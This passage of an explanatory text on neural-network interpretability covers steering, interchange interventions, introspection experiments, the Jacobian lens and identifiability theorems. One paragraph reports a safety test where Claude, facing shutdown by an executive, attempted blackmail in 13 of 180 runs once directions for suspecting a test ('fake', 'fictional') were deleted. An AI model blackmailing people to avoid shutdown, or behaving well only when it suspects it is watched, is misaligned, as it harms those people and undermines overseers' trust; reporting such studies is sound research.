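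Steering can also test a translation between two networks. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used a linear map to convert directions from one language model into another's space, then steered the second model with them. The same map worked for different concepts, and directions from small models could steer larger ones. This is better evidence of shared representations than finding similar distances between concepts in both models, because the test succeeds only if the translated direction changes the second model's output.

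### Swapping a state between two inputs

Steering shows that a direction pushes the output towards a concept. An interchange intervention tests a more precise prediction. The researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies part of its activity from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes a + b and then adds c. The first input is 2, 3 and 4, with the answer 9. The second is 6, 1 and 5, with the answer 12. If a certain group of units holds a + b, copying their activity from the second run into the first should replace 5 with 7 and change the answer to 7 + 4 = 11. If the units held a single input, a different sum or none of these, the answer would not be 11.

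| What the copied units hold | New answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| **a + b** | **7 + 4 = 11** |
| a + c | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The whole sum | 12 |

One swap could give the predicted answer by luck, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

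These experiments test a relation called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where a simple account in terms of large-scale variables can be correct even though the details are hopelessly complicated. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which matching changes have matching effects. For swaps, this means that

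N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, v ← v(x′))

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The left side is the network's answer to x after h, the relevant part of its activity, takes the value it had for x′. The right side is the algorithm's answer to x after the same swap of its variable v, such as a + b. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers usually look for an approximate abstraction and measure how close it is by the share of swaps that match.

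If a variable is spread over many units, the researcher first needs an alignment map that gathers it into a few entries. The swap works as in Grant's comparison of two networks, except that the second system is an algorithm. A computer adjusts the map until as many swaps as possible give the same answer as the algorithm.

Even with a rotation, a swap can give the predicted answer before the network has carried out the step being tested. Suppose an early layer copies the three numbers, so its activity is (2, 3, 4) for the first input and (6, 1, 5) for the second. A rotation can put the sum of the first two units into one entry. Replacing that entry with its value from the second input raises both units equally until they add up to 7, which gives (3, 4, 4). The answer is then 11, as predicted, although the network has not yet added anything at that layer. The same layer would also pass the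 test for b + c, so the swaps can't show which pair the network adds first.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The problem gets much worse with more complex maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the inputs could be numbered in a list, that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that each answer can be reached from some possible state of every layer, and that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps. The researchers argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most language models.

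The proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Each input produces a different activity vector, so the map can identify the input, compute each step of the algorithm and write the results into separate entries. Swapping entries may create a combination that matches no real input, but the map can still turn it back into an activity vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

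Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They gave small language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right next word is "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. When the map was an eight-layer network, the swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout one model's training, including at the start, when its weights were random.

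Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated form, but if they allow complex maps, a perfect score may mean nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simple and complex maps.

### Which maps are justified

The simplest map leaves the activity as it is and assigns each variable to its own group of units. That would be reasonable for a model whose neurons mostly represent one thing each, but it would miss features that share neurons.

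Researchers usually choose rotations because the next layer can directly use a variable that lies along a direction, which is also why they prefer linear decoders. An eight-layer map might have to do a lot of computation that the network never does. A rotation can also handle some curved features. For example, it can gather the circle of weekdays into two entries, which the researcher then swaps together. In the experiment with names, rotations fitted the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task, as we would expect if they were picking up something real. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

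Any map researchers choose should work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' complex map failed on names that had not appeared in its training. For the adding network, a researcher could fit the map on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. Another useful check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and compare the scores, much as Hewitt and Liang compared real labels with random ones.

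The monkey experiments avoided most of this problem because Salzman and colleagues identified each site's preferred direction before stimulating it. They did not adjust that label to fit the monkeys' choices, so the choices were a real test of it. Researchers could do the same with a network by fitting the map to recorded activity alone before making any swaps. This would miss some variables, but a successful swap would be much more convincing.

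### States the system never enters by itself

An intervention may also put a system into a state it never enters on its own, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is set to ten times its normal maximum. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* found that steering worked best when the added vector was about half as long as a layer's typical activity vector, and that only a narrow range of strengths was useful.

Swaps can create a combination of values that doesn't occur naturally, even though each value comes from a real run. If the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), replacing the first entry of (1, 0) with the first entry of (0, 1) gives (0, 0), which is not on the circle.

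In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a more misleading case. Suppose unit 1 is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. Unit 2 is 0 for every real input, but if it rose to 1, the network would answer "dog". The network normally uses neither unit to recognise dogs. A researcher takes a cat input with activity (−1, 0) and replaces its activity along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with that of a dog input with activity (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the network answers "dog". Activity along this direction differs between cats and dogs, and changing it changes the answer, so the direction seems to pass both tests. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have disputed whether such cases are illusions, but in this example the researcher can expose the problem by changing each unit separately.

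In brains, an electric current makes many neighbouring cells fire together in a way they normally wouldn't. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that stimulating cells while an animal looks at something may produce more natural activity than stimulation alone, because the artificial signal mixes with a real one. Salzman and colleagues stimulated cells while the monkeys watched real dots. If a monkey then chooses "up" slightly more often, that is better evidence of what the cells normally do than a stimulated mouse licking at a blank screen.

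## Reports by people and language models about their own states

In the experiments with moving dots, the researchers knew what was on the screen and could compare it with the monkey's choice. Nobody has comparable information about a thought that arises by itself, so Kunz and colleagues could not check their decoder on free thought. Usually the only check is to ask the person, and that works only if people can tell what they are thinking.

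### What people fail to report

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite a 1995 experiment by Aglioti and colleagues in which people's actions were more accurate than their reports. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. People's reports followed the illusion, but when they reached to pick up a disc, the gap between finger and thumb mostly matched its real size. Some part of the brain was using more accurate information about size than the person could report.

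People can also be wrong about their reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters secretly swapped some of the photographs, and many participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. So when a decoder's output conflicts with a person's report, the decoder may be right, but finding out requires a third source of evidence.

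Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not they are in it. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the answer.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can check a model's report by creating the state it is supposed to describe. Jack Lindsey (2025) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words to get a direction for "bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activity, added the "bread" direction, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

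Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although a model that gives false alarms 3 percent of the time would still give none in 100 trials about one time in 20. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have written a sentence about bread and inferred from its own words that something was odd.

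Adding a direction might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey counts a report as introspection if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, so that "I am thinking about love" reflects more than a tendency to write "love". The experiment is good evidence that reports on the successful trials met the first three conditions, but Lindsey did not test the fourth directly.

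Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. The researchers inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked the model whether the reply was intentional. Normally it answered that it was an accident. If the researchers had added the "bread" direction to the model's activity before the reply, it was more likely to answer that the reply was intentional, and it made up a reason.

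### Noticing a change and naming it

Several teams followed up on these experiments in 2026, and most found that models can detect an injection at least some of the time. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms across several wordings of the question in two open models. The ability depended on later training. Before that training, one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, reported an injected thought about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In the trained version, deleting a direction involved in refusing requests raised detection from 11 to 64 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7 percent. A model may therefore deny having an injected thought because it has learned to deny such things.

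In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept at one of ten marked places in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model where it was. Three fairly small models chose the right place on 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten places. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this result. But these figures are for the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier tests. False alarms ranged from 0 to 87 percent, depending on the model, on whether the labels were digits, letters or words, and on whether they were in order.

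Small models can fail the original test badly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made them just as likely to shift towards "yes" on a factual question whose answer was no as on the test question, and this general shift accounted for the whole effect. The paper says this may not apply to larger models.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, and Qwen3-235B detected 54 percent of injections at the best layer. But it named at most 14 percent correctly at any layer, and 75 percent of its wrong answers were "apple". If the model could partly identify the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one. Even the correct answers may not come from recognising the concept,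 because adding a "bread" direction makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it recognises the concept.

Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, the injected model was as likely to report a thought in another model as in itself. At one of the better layers, it answered 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more "yes" answers to the real question at these layers, and concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

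*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even accurate detection counts as introspection. A model might respond to an irregularity in its activity without representing that activity as its own, much as a person can find a sentence odd without knowing how they process language.

There is fairly good evidence that some models can detect an injected concept, but much weaker evidence that they can identify it. Checking a reading of "bread" against a model's report requires the model to identify the concept. An injection is also an artificial disturbance, so a model that detects one might still be unable to report its ordinary states.

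### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied those ordinary states. They looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words if asked, whether or not it was about to do so. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer affects what the model writes then or later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activity vector at layer ℓ for token t, and let h_final,t′ be the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, is a table of how much each number in the last vector changes when each number in the earlier one rises slightly. The researchers average it over pairs of tokens and 1,000 prompts:

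J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ at or after t.

The averaging separates a model's general tendency to say a word from how the model is using that word at the moment. Activity for "France" pushes the model towards "Paris" in a question about capitals and towards "euro" in a question about money. Over many prompts these particular effects should largely cancel, leaving the tendency to say "France".

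Suppose each vector has only two numbers and there are only two prompts.

| Change at layer ℓ | Effect in prompt 1 | Effect in prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number rises by 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Second number rises by 1 | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

To read the activity vector (1, 2), the lens adds one lot of the first average and two lots of the second, which gives (3, 2). It then compares the result with the vector the model uses for each word when it chooses its output. If these are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "legs" and (−1, 0) for "canoe", the scores are 3, 2 and −3, so "spider" comes first. The real lens also rescales the vector and turns the scores into probabilities:

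lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U holds the output vectors for all the words, norm does the rescaling, and softmax produces the probabilities.

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, the lens can't write a sentence, but it requires no labels and no training of another model.

### The J-space

The lens also gives each word a direction at each layer. In the example, the score for "spider" is the first number plus the second, so its direction is (1, 1), and the direction for "legs" is (0, 1). The J-space is the set of activity vectors you can build by adding a few of these directions, none with a negative weight. With one word, (2, 2) is in the J-space because it is twice the direction for "spider", but (1, 2) is not. With two words, (1, 2) is in it because it is the sum of the directions for "spider" and "legs". Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 words. They need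 a limit because a model has more words than its vectors have numbers, and with enough words you could build almost any vector.

Most activity vectors are only partly in the J-space. The researchers split each vector into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder, then tested each part separately by swapping it between concepts.

| What they split | Share in the J-space | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder |
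|---|---|---|---|
| The vector for a concept, such as a sport | 6–7% (median) | New concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials | 5% |
| A probe for an unspoken step in reasoning | About 10–15% | Answer changed as predicted in 61% of trials | 28% |

The remainder seems to work mainly by bringing the concept back into the J-space at later layers. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder's effect fell from 5 percent to zero in the first test and from 28 to 6 percent in the second.

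The 6 to 7 percent is a share of the vector's variance, which here means its squared length, so the J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The experiment tested whether the model could name the concept, and this small part was enough for that, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of its knowledge about football the model can report. Some of the other 93 percent may not belong to the concept, since a separate analysis with a sparse autoencoder found that features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. An observer learns very little about that 93 percent from a correct report of "football", though a probe might still be able to read it.

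### Report and deliberate control

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". In another test, they added the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts, and Claude named lightning as the thought. However, the researchers had written the start of Claude's reply, including the claim that it had detected something, so this tested whether Claude could name the thought, not whether it could detect it.

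The researchers built the lens from effects on the model's words, so some link between the J-space and the model's reports was inevitable. Tests of what else the J-space does are more informative. In one, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" during the copying, although the output didn't mention fruit. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

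This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it may seem, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. The clearer evidence is that telling the model a concept was irrelevant made the concept appear much less often than merely mentioning it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept had little effect.

When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the word "damn" appeared in the lens on 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for the same model before its training as an assistant. They tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure. But they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear, and the instruction alone might have caused it.

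### Silent steps and automatic skills

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The lens showed "spider" partway through, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

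The "ant" direction might have partly encoded "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer instead of an earlier step. To check this, the researchers compared the animal swap with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network, by about 17 percent of its depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" led Claude to give the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. This is strong evidence that separate parts of the model draw on one representation of the country. Countries were a favourable case, though. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192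 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the edit was made at double strength.

Much of what Claude does hardly depends on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. As with the discs, the behaviour relied on the right information even though the report was wrong.

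They also deleted the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The strongest version of this deletion reduced its accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write down. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the steps in the J-space.

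The lens can also reveal things that a model represents but doesn't mention. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude wrote anything. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, but in 13 when the researchers deleted the directions for these and similar words. Its suspicion that it was being tested was therefore part of the reason it behaved well, though it still declined in most runs after the deletion.

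### What the lens misses

Each direction stands for a single token, so the lens shows "blackmail" only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built another version for about 12,700 whole words and used it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" and change a composer's stated nationality from Russian to German. But they had to choose the words in advance, and this version sometimes shows the final answer too early. Both versions only list words, without showing how they fit together.

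The lens is also an approximation. It treats the effect of a small change as proportional to its size and uses the same average for every prompt. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the network, and they don't know whether that part contains nothing reportable or the lens misses what is there.

The published experiments rely heavily on models that outsiders cannot inspect. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

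### Comparison with the human workspace

"J-space" is named after the Jacobian, and its interpretation comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, specialised processes in the brain mostly work separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many of them at once. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison with J-space but have a stake in it. They discussed drafts with Lindsey, and Anthropic's team ran some new experiments in response.

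Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities. The J-space holds what the model can report, takes up a small share of its activity, and supplies the same information to many later processes. Flexible reasoning depends on it, while routine skills mostly do not. They find it especially interesting that the J-space emerged because it was useful, without anyone designing it.

In people, entry to the workspace is sudden. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity either spreads widely or dies away. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown anything like this. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activity for one country or the other. This answers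 part of the objection, although it is unclear whether the limits on what can enter the workspace are like those in people.

The J-space typically holds about 25 active word directions, while human working memory holds perhaps three or four items. The difference is smaller if we count ideas instead of words, because several words often describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

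Other differences between brains and language models are harder to dismiss. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular neurons with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions across units that also do other things. Signals in the brain circulate and can sustain a thought, but a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers, though it can extend its reasoning by writing words and reading them back. The model also has no body, and a conversation does not change its long-term connections, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of itself as continuing over time.

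One proposal is to test models with the methods that researchers use on people. For example, researchers can test whether a model needs its J-space to connect two things separated by a gap. If a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", the model has to carry that information past the words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at this when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap.

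### Access and felt experience

Philosophers call information "access-conscious" if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide its actions. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. Gurnee and colleagues present their results as evidence about access and take no position on how access relates to experience.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace, and they expect the supposed extra problem of experience to disappear as scientists explain the processing. They acknowledge that critics could instead argue that the theory must be wrong if Claude has a workspace but feels nothing. Both sides can accept every measurement of the J-space, so the dispute can't be settled by them. The measurements have even less bearing on theories that tie experience to biological tissue.

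Claude's own descriptions of experience don't settle it either. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest J-space directions in some layers, Claude still wrote fluently about its own processing but mentioned feelings and sensations far less. The same happened when they asked it to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience, whether the experience is supposed to be its own or someone else's.

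## Mathematical results and tests where the right answer is known

More recordings help only if that kind of data can answer the question. Statisticians call something identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. If all you know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, you can't work out what they are, however many times someone tells you the sum. Several theorems address whether a network's concepts are identifiable. A few experiments instead test methods for reading concepts on systems where researchers already know the answer.

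### The same behaviour from different activity

The basic obstacle appears in a very simple network with two layers and no non-linear steps. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Now multiply W₁ by any table Q that has an inverse, and multiply W₂ by the inverse:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activity is now Qh instead of h.

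Suppose the hidden layer has two units, and the output copies the first unit's activity as a score for how animal-like something is. If Q adds three times the second unit's activity to the first, the new output layer has to subtract that amount to give the same score.

| | Original hidden activity | Altered hidden activity | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 2 |
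| wolf | (2, 2) | (8, 2) | 2 |
| canoe | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |

The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the original network and the canoe in the altered one. Distances in the two networks correlate at only 0.32, although the networks behave identically. A probe that classifies anything above 1 on the first unit as an animal works on the original network, but in the altered one it would also classify the canoe as an animal.

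Someone who records the hidden layer knows which of the two networks they have, but much of what they measure may have arisen by chance in training and not be needed for the task.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight tables that solves a given task in a network of this kind. The solutions vary so much that the researchers could arrange the hidden activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They then changed the weights at random, while ensuring that the network still solved the task, and applied the usual tools. A decoder trained at the start soon became inaccurate. When solving the task was the only restriction on the weights, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks being compared performed the same task. How well one network's activity predicted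 another's depended mostly on whether each carried information irrelevant to its task, and much less on whether they performed the same task.

This may matter for brains, where the neural activity evoked by a stimulus often drifts over time while perception and behaviour stay the same. A decoder trained on someone's brain activity last year could fail today even if their thoughts have not changed.

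Noise disturbs some solutions more than others. In the example, a small random error in the output weights is multiplied by the hidden activity, so the expected squared error for "dog" is proportional to 2² + 1² = 5 in the original network and 5² + 1² = 26 in the altered one. Braun and colleagues proved that in the networks least disturbed by noise in their weights, the task and the data completely determine the distances between hidden patterns. Minimizing the effect of noise in the input does not determine these distances, and neither does requiring good performance on new data.

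Synapses are noisy, and engineers often penalise large weights. The penalty also fixes the distances in these networks, though at different values. Real systems therefore probably use only a small part of the freedom they have, which would help explain why separately trained networks resemble one another.

Most networks also apply a non-linear function between layers, which rules out most choices of Q but still leaves a lot of freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a non-linear network to classify handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

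### Why hidden causes are hard to recover

A researcher might hope to go further and recover the hidden causes of the activity. Suppose an object's size and brightness vary independently and together determine a network's activity. The researcher sees only the activity and looks for two independent quantities that could have produced it.

If size and brightness vary independently and are each spread evenly over a range, their combinations fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the square a diamond. When the first new quantity is at its maximum, the second can only have its middle value, so the two are not independent and a researcher can reject them as the underlying causes. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence. It fails if size and brightness both follow bell curves, because their combinations then form a round cloud that looks the same from every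 angle.

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence is not enough to identify the causes if the activity can depend on them in any non-linear way. For example, one can stretch size and brightness so that each follows a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud, and squeeze each new quantity back until it is evenly spread. The combinations fill a square again, but each new quantity is a mixture of size and brightness. These mixtures are as independent as the real causes and explain the activity equally well.

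Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to give each hidden cause its own unit without using labels. These methods cannot work in general without assumptions about the causes or how they produce the data. The positive theorems all add such assumptions, so their value depends on whether real networks meet those assumptions.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

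In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that researchers often treat as one. The first is whether training the same kind of network again gives the same representations. The second is whether those representations match the real causes behind the data, which they could fail to do even if every training run gave the same ones.

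The best-known positive result on the first question, by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues in 2021, concerns the last activity vector a language model computes before choosing a word. The model scores each word by multiplying this vector by a vector stored for that word. The difference between two words' scores is their log-odds, a measure of how much more likely one is than the other.

Suppose the last vector is (3, 1) in one network and (a, b) in another, and each word has the same probability in both networks. In the first network, the log-odds of "bone" against "the" are the first number, 3, and the log-odds of "leaf" against "the" are the second, 1. The other network has different word vectors, so its log-odds are a + b and a − b. Since the probabilities match, a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, which gives (2, 1). The same calculation converts any other vector, so one linear map translates the first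 network's last layer into the second's.

The theorem requires enough different words to solve the equations, and real models have far more than that. It also requires the two networks to make identical predictions, which real networks never do. Nelson and colleagues cite later work showing that two models' predictions can be very close by a standard measure while their last vectors are quite different. Even an exact linear map may not preserve distances, as in the example of the dog and the canoe.

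Nelson and colleagues extended the result to inner layers. If two networks compute the same outputs, their inner activity must match up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²),

where c does not depend on the network, and 1 + L limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. If they preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. If they can change distances by 1 percent, the limit is already 0.14c, and at 10 percent it is 0.46c.

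This assumption is hard to test. It is fairly plausible for an autoencoder, which must keep different inputs apart to reproduce them, but a classifier can discard differences. The theorem does not cover the output layer in the example, because that layer gives the dog and the wolf the same score, which shrinks the distance between them to zero. Some common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

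Nelson and colleagues then used ICA to remove the remaining rotation, which leaves only the order and signs of the components undetermined. On artificial data with known causes, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA did as well as some of the best specialised methods at separating the causes. On microscope images of cells, the same method helped separate biological differences from differences between batches of images. But ICA of this kind can't find more components than there are neurons, so it would miss most of the features in a network that relies on superposition.

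### When a set of concepts is unique

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, offer a general way to work out which assumptions are enough to make concepts identifiable. One list contains every redefinition of the concepts that fits the assumptions about the concepts themselves. A second contains every redefinition that fits the assumptions about how concepts produce activity. The data cannot rule out a redefinition that is on both lists. If the only redefinitions on both lists are harmless, such as relabelling, the concepts are identifiable.

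In the size and brightness example, the bell-curve trick is on the first list because the new quantities are also independent. If activity depends linearly on the causes, the trick is not on the second list, because stretching is non-linear.

Squires and Ravikumar also apply the method to sparse dictionaries, which can hold more concepts than there are neurons. The concept directions are fixed, up to their order and scale, if three conditions hold:

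1. Every activity vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most s concept directions.
2. Every combination of s concepts can occur, in any amounts.
3. In any group of up to 2s directions, none is a weighted sum of the others.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two neurons, meets the third condition if only one feature is active at a time. It fails the condition if two can be active at a time, because the vector (0.5, 0.87) could be A plus B or a negative amount of C.

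The first condition holds only roughly, because sparse autoencoders always leave some error and some features may be curved. The second is the most doubtful, because some concepts hardly ever occur together, others almost always do, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. Large networks plausibly meet the third, since they have room for many features and few need to be active at once. But ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the third condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and different training runs do produce different dictionaries.

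Ambiguity also arises when the same concept can produce different patterns at random. Suppose a group of neurons shows only two patterns, U and V, each half the time. Each pattern might stand for one concept. Or one concept might be present 75 percent of the time, producing U in two thirds of those cases and V in the rest, while another is present the other 25 percent of the time and always produces V. The recordings would look the same, but V would identify a concept with certainty under the first explanation, while both concepts would be equally likely given V under the second.

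*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives guarantees for a more modest aim, labelling a neuron from a fixed list of concepts. Suppose the list has 1,000 concepts and a researcher tests the neuron on 10,000 randomly chosen images. With 95 percent confidence, every label's measured accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. But accuracy is a poor guide for rare concepts, because a neuron that never fires is 99.9 percent accurate for something that appears in one image in a thousand. For a measure that corrects for rarity, the same calculation gives a margin of 73 points, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the concepts on the list, so it doesn't rule out that the right concept is missing from it.

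### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's, whatever the other mind is like inside. They treat a mind as a model that uses hidden variables to predict what it observes. Two such minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may use different hidden variables. Each one's variable must satisfy a condition they call mediation, which means that once you know the variable, one observation gives you no further help in predicting the other.

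Alice's variable must also meet a second condition, redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from either observation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example. In a box of gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature in either of two separate regions, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you no more information about those in the other.

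If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable must determine it. Both observations contain the temperature, and Bob's variable must account for everything they have in common, so it must contain the temperature too, though it may also contain other information. No other kind of variable comes with this guarantee. Bob could use either observation itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation alone determines her variable.

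Whether "dog" qualifies depends on the observations. Two photographs of the same dog both show that it is a dog, but they may also both show a torn ear, which "dog" does not explain. Two large groups of dogs work better, because either group would show what dogs are generally like, and the quirks of individual dogs in one group would be little help in predicting those in the other.

The theorem does not make the translation easy to find. A simple decoder may be unable to extract the answer, as with the retina's signals about a cat. The theorem also does not settle Quine's puzzle, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply in exactly the same situations and so carry the same information.

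The two conditions can hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will almost always come up more often in the second batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side Carol noted, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The theorem's limit here is twice this error, so someone who knows the coin's true bias has an average uncertainty of at most 0.12 bits about that side. In general, the limit is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

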